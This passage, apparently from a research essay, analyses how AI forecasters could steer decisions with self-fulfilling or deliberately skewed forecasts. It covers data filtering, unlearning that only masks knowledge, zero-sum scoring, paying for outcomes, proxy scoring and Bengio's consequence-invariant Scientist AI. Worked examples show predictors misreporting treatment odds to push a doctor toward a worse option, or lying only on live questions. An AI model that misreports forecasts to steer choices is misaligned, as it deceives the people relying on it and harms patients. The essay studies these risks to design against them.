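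Byrnes suggested going further and asking about a world without such systems. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, he imagines that his oracle has found a cure for cancer and is in all the newspapers. If someone asks it how Alzheimer's disease might be cured, it may describe scientists consulting a famous oracle. He therefore recommends asking for the most likely scenario in which the cure comes from "a group with no access to any AI oracles". Nobody in that world uses an oracle's forecast to choose an action, so the predictor has no role to exploit.

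The drawback is that the imaginary world differs from the real one. Rubi and Johannes say that a world without AI could still produce useful research on aligning AI, but not good policies for delaying it. A hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale. If other AI systems adjust doses and watch for complications, recovery rates from a world without AI are wrong for today's patients. The question also has to be about giving B to this patient, since doctors in the imaginary world may again be saving B for the sickest.

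Deciding what the imaginary world should exclude is also hard. Rubi and Johannes note that many existing systems make predictions, and that people can produce self-fulfilling prophecies without any machine, as they do in asset bubbles. Developers can't train on real outcomes from the imaginary world, because it never existed. If they trained on imagined outcomes instead, the predictor might learn to imagine worlds that are easy to predict. Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the predictor in the imaginary world with a simple one that gives fixed probabilities. This keeps that world closer to ours, because people there don't look for another oracle.

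### Filtering the training data

For a language model, the most direct way to withhold self-knowledge is to remove text about AI systems before training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) showed that filtering can keep a model from learning a subject. They removed medicine from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed individual tokens (words or parts of words), the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, it did as well as an ordinary model trained with about a thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

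Filtering individual tokens helps because models can learn from passing mentions. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases in English documents. A predictor could learn about AI forecasters in the same way, from one sentence in an article about hospital budgets.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute and did no detectable harm to unrelated abilities. The models still lacked most of the removed knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on the subject. But they could use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them. This is a serious weakness for hiding a predictor's role in a decision, because the doctor's question may supply the facts that the filter removed.

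In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues filtered out a more relevant subject, discussion of AI. Their blocklist flagged 9.3% of the documents used in the main stage of training. The filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven capability tests, compared with 0.49 for an unfiltered one. In scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option, filtering reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%.

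However, the filter left basic knowledge about AI in place by design, and the test prompts told the models that they were AI assistants. So the experiment shows that removing a good deal of text about AI is feasible, but not that this keeps a model from knowing what it is. Adding documents about AI systems behaving well reduced misaligned choices to 9% without any filtering. If steering responds to training text in the same way, showing a predictor examples of honest forecasters might work better than keeping it ignorant, but nobody has tested this.

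Developers could instead use text written before chatbots became common. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found that the phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a collection of 383 billion tokens released in 2020, but that phrases such as "the chatbot said" occur 138 times. A forecaster trained on the Pile would also need recent news, which is full of references to AI. Training a model to be a chat assistant usually teaches it that it is an AI anyway, so the developers would have to skip or change that step.

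Removing knowledge after training is less reliable. Rathi and Radford found that their token filtering was ten times as robust to deliberate retraining as a leading removal method. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) reports that teaching a model to answer "I don't know" only masks what it knows. A predictor trained this way might deny knowing that doctors use its forecasts and still use that knowledge when choosing what to report. Methods that scramble the model's internal representation of a subject erase more, but the model then rarely recognises that it lacks the knowledge. This is a defect in most applications, though here it would be harmless or even helpful.

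All these methods can also make the predictor less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that filtering out pessimistic writing about AI may reduce a model's general capabilities, especially its ability to help with alignment research. A forecaster that knows little about AI would also be little help with any decision that involves AI.

### Hiding the aims or the other options

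The decision maker can avoid saying which outcome she wants, but the predictor can usually infer it from the question. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out its users' aims without being told. Neutral labels such as "outcome 1" don't help if the predictor needs to know that outcome 1 is the patient's recovery to forecast it. She could ask about twenty outcomes without revealing which ones she cares about. But the earlier example with action C showed that honesty isn't always the predictor's best policy, even when it is completely uncertain about her aims.

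The doctor could also hide the list of options by asking about each treatment in a separate conversation, so that the predictor asked about B doesn't know the alternative. This alone doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose the scorer grades each conversation only if the doctor gives the treatment it was about, and otherwise scores it as zero. Under the plain log score, the predictor then does best by talking the doctor out of whichever treatment she asks about, just as it would favour an action whose result nobody records.

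Adding 0.693 to every score, so that a forecast of 0.5 scores zero, reverses the incentive for B. If the predictor thinks the forecast for the other treatment is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, its best report for B is about 0.33, although it knows the true chance is 0.25. It exaggerates to make the doctor more likely to choose B, without knowing anything about the alternative.

Separate conversations help more by making live questions look like old records, which also mention only one treatment. If nine out of ten such questions are about past patients who received B, the predictor's best report falls to about 0.253. It would gain almost nothing by exaggerating, because an exaggeration would hardly ever change a decision and the scorer would nearly always check it.

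### Can the predictor work out what nobody told it?

The objection to all these methods is that a capable predictor can infer what its developers have hidden. Rubi and Johannes suspect that a predictor might infer its own existence from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions". *Connecting the Dots* (2024) gives some experimental support. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, although no document stated it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier work in which models could infer what behaviour they were being trained to show. A model trained on thousands of forecasting questions might therefore work out that it is a forecaster.

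The predictor can also infer a question's purpose from the question itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that when researchers asked Claude 3 Opus to describe its situation, it correctly said that it was part of a study of AI self-awareness, which the prompt had not mentioned. Removing obvious clues may not be enough. A commenter on Byrnes's post said that a former employer, which collected personal data for advertising insights, removed identifying details to the legal standard for export from the EU but could still narrow a record down to about three people on average.

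A predictor has to know several facts at once to steer the decision, so hiding one of them may be enough to prevent it. Suppose a predictor is 80% sure of each of three facts: that a question is live, that the doctor will follow the forecasts, and that the forecasts are its own. If these doubts are independent, it is only 51% sure of all three, just below the 52% it needs for the crude lie to raise its expected score when the doctor would otherwise give A. But if it is 90% sure of each, it is 73% sure of all three, which is enough for the crude lie. Even at 51%, a milder lie, with both reports near 0.37, would raise its expected score by 0.033.

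So doubt about these facts limits how much the predictor can gain, but only complete ignorance of one of them removes the gain entirely. The doubts are also unlikely to be independent. If a doctor tells the predictor that she will follow its ratings, she resolves most of them at once.

The best fact to withhold from a predictor is probably that the forecasts are its own. It needs to know about doctors, treatments and perhaps even other forecasting systems to forecast well, and most questions reveal the decision maker's aims. But it can forecast the effects of A and B without knowing that it is the system the doctor consults. If Byrnes is right that third-person facts never add up to a first-person perspective, it also can't infer that it is this system from the facts it needs. But he has not shown how to build a predictor that lacks this knowledge, and whether one would form a self-model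 unprompted is still disputed.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that may forecast the effects of its own outputs. The proposal relies on training that never rewards the predictor for those effects, rather than on keeping it ignorant of its role.

Training can also select for steering in a predictor that doesn't know its role, as it did with the learners that consisted of only two numbers. If developers filter every mention of AI from a model's training text but then reward the model for its scores on live decisions, they still reinforce forecasts that lead doctors to choose B. Training only on hidden forecasts protects against this, as long as the forecasts don't leak.

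## Letting the predictor know while removing the gain from steering

Developers who can't hide a predictor's role from it can try to ensure that it gains nothing from knowing that role. The predictor may then know that the doctor follows its forecasts, and that a low number for A will lead her to choose B, but have nothing to gain by using this knowledge. Some proposals change how the predictor earns its score. Another changes the training so that the effects of forecasts never influence which predictor the developers end up with.

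### Paying for the result

One option is to pay the predictor for good outcomes instead of accurate forecasts. Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out which payment schemes lead an expert to recommend the best action and honestly forecast how well it will turn out. In all of them, the decision maker in effect gives or sells the expert shares in the project, and each share pays a fixed amount per unit of utility the decision maker obtains.

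Suppose success is worth 1 to her and failure 0. The price of shares rises steadily from zero as the expert buys, so that m shares cost m²/2 in total. If she ends up with utility u, his profit is

mu − m²/2

He maximizes his expected profit by buying until the next share costs as much as he expects it to pay. In the A/B example, he buys half a share if she takes A, for an expected profit of 0.125, and a quarter of a share if she takes B, for an expected profit of 0.031. Steering her to B would therefore cost him 0.094 in expected profit. The number of shares he buys equals the chance of success, so his purchase also reveals that chance.

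Oesterheld and Conitzer also proved that, apart from edge cases, no such scheme can strictly reward honesty about anything except the best action and its expected utility. Suppose a project can also end in partial success, worth 0.5. If the true chances of failure, partial success and full success are 10%, 80% and 10%, the expert loses nothing by reporting 25%, 50% and 25%, because the expected utility is 0.5 either way. Rewarding him for the accuracy of the whole distribution would again let him gain by steering the decision. Under the Brier score, an expert who recommends an action with ten equally likely outcomes scores 0.1 on average, while one who recommends an action certain to end in disaster scores 1.

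When a decision maker consults several experts, she must not let anyone profit from her failure, so nobody may bet against the project. She also can't generally pay experts according to how much they changed her mind, as prediction markets do.

The expert must know that she will pay him this way. If she asks only for a recommendation, he must also know what she wants, because an expert who thinks she wants failure will recommend B. If she asks for full forecasts instead, not knowing what she wants can make him more honest, as Oesterheld remarked. For example, an expert who doesn't know whether she values partial success at 0.3 or 0.7 can no longer swap one set of chances for the other without risking a loss.

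### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson keeps the reward for accuracy but makes it relative. Two predictors forecast the results of every action, and the scorer subtracts each one's score from the other's. If p₁ and p₂ are their forecasts for the action taken and o is the outcome, the first predictor receives

s(p₁, o) − s(p₂, o)

where s is an ordinary strictly proper score, such as the log score. With more predictors, the scorer subtracts the average score of the others. The scores always add up to zero.

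An honest forecast's expected log score is 0.131 better for B than for A. But if both predictors are honest, both get this improvement, and it cancels out. Each can therefore gain only by being more accurate than its rival about whichever action the decision maker takes, not from that action being more predictable.

The decision maker also needs a rule for disagreements. In Hudson's main version she is optimistic, which means that for each action she believes whichever forecast she likes better. Here is how this works out in the A/B example, when both predictors know the true odds:

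| First predictor | Second predictor | Action taken | First predictor's expected score | Second predictor's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | A | 0 | 0 |
| Puts A just below 0.25 | Honest | A | −0.144 | +0.144 |
| Puts A just below 0.25 | Puts A just below 0.25 | B | 0 | 0 |
| Puts B at 0.51 | Honest | B | −0.141 | +0.141 |

If only one predictor gives A a falsely low forecast, the decision doesn't change, because the decision maker believes the other's forecast of 0.50. If both do, she chooses B, but this is unstable because either predictor can gain 0.144 from the other by switching to an honest forecast for A, which leads her to choose A.

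Under plain log scores, the same pair of lies would be stable. Each predictor would expect a score of −0.562, and one that switched to honesty would cause A to be chosen again and lower its expected score to −0.693. So a predictor has to know about the change in scoring to abandon the lie. If it is unsure which scores will be used, it gains by switching to honesty only when it is more than about 48% confident of the relative scores. In this case, knowing how its forecasts select the action and how they will be scored gives the predictor a reason to be honest.

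Hudson proves the general result for equilibria, where no predictor can do better by changing only its own forecasts. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action she would choose if she knew the true odds, and both predictors forecast that action honestly. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules achieve this. Hudson concludes that developers are very unlikely to create such incentives by accident.

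The forecast for the rejected action can still be wrong, but only within limits. In the A/B example, if one predictor forecasts less than about 8% for B, its rival can forecast just above 50%, get B chosen and still be the more accurate of the two. So in equilibrium the forecasts for B lie between about 8% and 50%. If the decision maker wants exact forecasts for other actions too, she can randomise only among the actions she would be willing to take. With a single predictor, she must give every action some chance of being chosen, even those that look terrible.

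Hudson's method also works with a very long list of actions, which matters because a vague action leaves room for influence. If a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor can push him towards a cheap dish by forecasting that he won't enjoy his meal. He could instead list every dish at every restaurant, split the list in half, ask the predictors which half would lead to the better lunch, and repeat with that half until one dish is left. He would find the best of a thousand dishes in about ten comparisons, and the predictors would have no incentive to mislead him at any stage.

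### When the predictors know different things

The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true odds. Suppose one of them sincerely believes B succeeds only 5% of the time, perhaps because the hospital's records include B only in the sickest patients. Its better-informed rival can then report 51% for B. The doctor gives B, and the patient's chance of success falls from 50% to 25%. Steering is profitable again because the rival expects to gain 0.084, even though its forecast is badly wrong.

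Trusting the more optimistic forecast also exposes the doctor to honest mistakes. If one predictor sincerely puts B at 60%, she gives B even though the other correctly puts it at 25%. The better-informed predictor expects to gain 0.253 from its rival's mistake, so it has no reason to prevent the error. If she had averaged the forecasts, she would have chosen A. Hudson shows that averaging also works in general with two predictors, provided she maximises expected utility. With three or more, a single honest predictor may not be able to outweigh the others.

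Two copies of the same model have nearly equal knowledge, but if they always give the same forecasts, each scores zero whatever they report. A predictor that treats its copy's forecast as fixed still does best by being honest, but an acausal predictor, which expects its copy to make the same choice, sees no difference in score between honesty and lying. Hudson's training avoids this problem because each update holds the rival copy's forecast fixed, whatever the model believes about its copy.

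### Does the decision maker have to specify what she wants?

Hudson's main objection to rewarding the predictor for results is that someone must specify the decision maker's utility function. If people could specify it reliably, developers could train an AI system to maximise it and wouldn't need forecasts to choose actions.

Oesterheld disputed this in a discussion with Hudson about an early version of the zero-sum proposal. He argued that the decision maker never has to write down her utility function, because she can make her choice based on full forecasts and then rate the single outcome that occurs. With zero-sum scoring she doesn't need to rate the outcome, but she must still compare probability distributions, which are huge in any realistic decision. He thought people would be much better at judging one actual outcome than a distribution, and worried that predictors would learn to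 make distributions look good.

Hudson replied that it is safer for a person to look at the possible consequences and choose for herself than to let a specified utility function choose for her. Oesterheld answered that she can do this under either method. He added that under both methods, a predictor's incentives depend on what it thinks she values. For example, if she is choosing between chocolate ice cream, strawberry ice cream and mud, the predictor has little reason to think carefully about the mud.

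As Oesterheld points out, paying for results doesn't require a utility function written in advance, but it gives the predictor a stake in how the decision maker rates the outcome. Hudson notes that this kind of payment can fail if the outcome changes what she values or her ability to report it honestly. A predictor that profits from high ratings would favour an action that left her easily pleased. With zero-sum scoring, such an action would benefit neither of two equally informed predictors.

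Zero-sum scoring also works for a wider range of preferences, as Oesterheld acknowledged. A doctor might rule out every treatment with more than a 1% chance of killing the patient, then choose the remaining treatment with the best average outcome. No utility function over single outcomes can represent that preference, but she can apply it directly to the forecasts.

Oesterheld suggested a simpler way to use two predictors, by giving them different jobs. One, the adviser, recommends an action and earns money in proportion to the resulting utility. The other, the forecaster, makes forecasts only for the recommended action and receives an ordinary accuracy score. In the A/B example, the adviser recommends A and the forecaster reports 0.50. This works even if they have different information, as long as the forecaster can't influence the recommendation. If the forecaster reports first, it has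 an incentive to mislead the adviser towards B. This method also relies on ratings of the outcomes, so the adviser has the same stake in them as before.

### Scoring a test instead of the outcome

A forecaster can gain by steering the decision because the action chosen determines which outcome the scorer sees. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) propose instead scoring forecasts of a proxy that the decision maker can observe whichever action she chooses. The proxy might be noisy evidence that she already holds about one of the actions.

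Suppose a doctor has tested how the patient's cells respond to one of the treatments, without saying which. As in Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the result is favourable two times in three if the treatment would work and one time in three if it wouldn't. An honest predictor gives a favourable test a 50% chance for A and a 41.7% chance for B. The doctor triples each number and subtracts 1 to recover the chances of success, which are 50% and 25%. She then chooses A, and the scorer grades the forecast for whichever treatment she tested.

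Lying about A no longer changes what the scorer will check. But the penalty for lying is small, because a noisy test makes the two treatments look alike. To make B look better, the predictor only has to lower its forecast for A from 50% to just below 41.7%. The expected penalty is 0.007 if the test is equally likely to concern either treatment. If the predictor thinks there is more than about a 5% chance that the scorer will really grade the implied chances of success on the patient's outcome, it expects to gain by lying. Multiplying the test scores by 20 would raise that threshold to about 52%.

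Wang and Pfeiffer offer two variants for a decision maker with no evidence of her own. She can give one adviser a share of her profit in return for his evidence, and ask the other experts to forecast that evidence. Or she can ask two people for their evidence and reward them for agreeing, with a penalty based on earlier tasks to stop them always giving the same answer. All the versions assume that each person's evidence is independent, given how the action would turn out, and the two variants also fail if participants collude. Copies of one AI model would often violate the independence assumption, since they tend to make the same mistakes.

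Another weakness is that the predictor has no reason to reveal anything the test can't detect. If it knows A has a dangerous side effect that never shows up in cell samples, mentioning the side effect will not improve its score.

In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulation, three simple learning programs forecast the evidence of a decision maker, who learned to act on their forecasts. After about five million rounds, the decisions were as good as those of an ideal calculation using everyone's evidence. The programs learned from their scores, without any explanation of the rules. A predictor must understand a scoring rule to respond to it in a new situation, but training can make it honest without that understanding if the rule determines its reward from the start.

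### Training that ignores the effects of forecasts

A new scoring rule gives a predictor that optimizes for a high score a reason to be honest, but Bengio and colleagues want to train a predictor that has no stake in the effects of its forecasts. They describe a Scientist AI that learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed set of data and some initial probabilities.

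If someone asks this predictor what would happen if it reported 0.24 for A, it should say that the doctor would give B. In training, this is another question with a right answer. When asked about A itself, it should still say 0.50, because that is what the data support.

Bengio and colleagues require that nothing in training rewards, penalises or ranks a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. The rule covers the training objective, the updates and the choice among saved versions of the model. It applies to consequences that someone predicts or desires as well as to ones that have occurred.

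Ordinary offline training on old questions already comes close to this, but the Scientist AI would treat text differently. Its data would mark each statement as either an established fact, such as a measurement, or something that somebody said. The predictor would then learn to explain why people say things instead of imitating them, since imitation might also teach it human goals. Its developers would not start from an existing language model, which is how developers usually build AI forecasters today.

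The paper also gives a mathematical definition of consequence-invariance. Let Q be a predictor, and let σ be any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past alone and changes no initial probabilities. The relabelled predictor σQ answers each question as Q would answer its relabelled version. A training objective J is consequence-invariant if

J(Q) = J(σQ)

for every such σ. The update rule must meet a matching condition, that the chance of moving from one predictor to another stays the same when σ relabels both.

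In the A/B example, if everyone knows that A's outcome is a coin flip, swapping its success and failure is a permitted relabelling. A predictor that misreports A's odds as 0.24 and reports 0.25 for B becomes, after the swap, one that reports 0.76 and 0.25. An objective that measures distance from the correct odds treats the two predictors alike, because 0.24 and 0.76 are equally far from 0.50. But in live use, the swap changes the choice from B to A and lowers the expected log score from −0.562 to −0.851, so training on live scores violates the condition.

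The condition doesn't constrain the predictor where no suitable relabelling exists. For instance, B's success and failure can't be swapped because they aren't equally likely. Bengio and colleagues illustrate another gap with a marker that moves left or right along a number line, where forecasts within a certain range make themselves true. A consequence-invariant predictor can't use its forecasts to drive the marker to +10 from both sides, because it must treat −10 in the same way. But it could hold the marker near zero, which is its own mirror image. They acknowledge that how much the condition protects depends on the number of such symmetries, which they don't analyse, and that the condition is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

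### The safety bound

Real training will never reach the posterior exactly, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous predictor along the way. They assume that a guardrail checks each answer and withholds it if the predictor expects it to raise the risk of some specified harm too much. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind this guardrail still raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answers at all. The bound is

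P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised predictors at any one level of training loss (the measure of error that training reduces). C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines of algebra if C is assumed to be finite, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. To suggest that R is small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks a mental health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the predictor to misjudge 100 messages for each user. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the 10,000 errors were independent, the share of predictors that made them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this number is only illustrative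 and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice the errors could easily be related, because a predictor that underrates every gradual harm would make all of them for the same reason.

The bound offers little protection against steering, because it is meant for harms that require many coordinated errors, and in the A/B example a single misreport is enough. Even a predictor that gave random numbers for A and B would rank B first half the time. Steering thousands of decisions would take many misreports, but they could all come from one consistent bias, such as understating the number for the less predictable action. The training objective gives stronger protection, because its target is the correct odds and it never rewards the predictor for changing the action.

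Bengio and colleagues exclude several other dangers from the argument, including honest mistakes due to too little data, deliberate misuse, data engineered to cause harm, and interactions among several predictors. They also assume, without proof, that the guardrail is adequate when the predictor is perfectly honest. Nobody can compute C or R directly. Finding many dangerous predictors at one level of loss would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

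### Goals that arise inside the model

Training might produce a network that pursues a goal its developers never rewarded, such as getting good scores in live use. That network could answer training questions honestly and lie about A only when it detects that a real doctor is asking.

Bengio and colleagues reply that if training reaches the exact minimum of the loss, the predictor equals the posterior and so cannot lie in this way. Before that point, they argue, a dangerous network would need a rare pattern of coordinated errors, and nothing in the training would lead towards it. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long-term plans harder. It can reason through explicit statements in ordinary language, whose probabilities are used in its forecast. A hidden plan would either show up in those statements or make them inconsistent, which raises the loss. They concede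 that this check could miss knowledge the network never puts into words.

These replies are weaker for steering than for elaborate plots. Steering needs no memory, since the predictor can lie and benefit within a single question. It may also add very little to the training loss. If a lie adds 0.144 to the loss on one training question in 10,000, the average loss rises by only 0.0000144. Bengio and colleagues require training to include a minimum share of safety-relevant questions, but this helps only if the network can't distinguish those questions from live ones.

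The rarity of such networks at random initialisation isn't very reassuring either. Hardly any random network forecasts well, but training finds ones that do, and it might favour goal-directed networks among them. This could happen, for example, if the machinery a network uses to predict how people plan also makes it easier for the network to plan for itself. C would then be large even though training never rewarded any effect of a forecast. Bengio and colleagues allow for accidental links of this kind. They suggest testing whether the quantities that guide training, such as gradients, also predict which networks are dangerous, but they report no results from such a test. Their replies give good reason to think that training wouldn't push a predictor towards choosing forecasts for their effects, but they don't rule out that this behaviour would arise as a by-product.

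### Data that earlier forecasts shaped

A hospital will want to retrain its predictor on new patients, some of whom received a treatment because an earlier version recommended it. Bengio and colleagues allow this, as long as the new outcomes enter the next training run only as evidence about the world. The current run uses fixed data, so it can't reward a predictor for making future data easier to predict.

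This is a good answer to the worry about rewards. If an earlier predictor lied about A and doctors gave B a thousand times, its successor learns from those cases that B works about 25% of the time. The records don't make lying about A more attractive.

But retraining can still preserve a mistake about A, as in the earlier example. The Scientist AI's design partly protects against this. An old forecast of 20% for A enters its data only as a record of a predictor's output, so an ideal successor would remain unsure about A instead of adopting the figure. It would still need other evidence to learn that A works half the time.

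Like the lender in the earlier example, the successor may also be unable to tell from its records what the earlier forecasts caused. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging simple situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. That would teach the predictor that forecasts can have effects, but not necessarily how strongly this hospital's doctors respond to them.

The hospital can also undo the protection by how it chooses between versions. Bengio and colleagues say that the results of deployment must not shape the selection of future predictors, but their mathematical condition covers only what happens within a training run. Even if each run follows the rules, a hospital that tries two versions in different wards and keeps the one with the better live scores will tend to select for steering, like the company in the earlier example. To avoid this, it would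 have to compare the versions on cases whose treatment neither had influenced.
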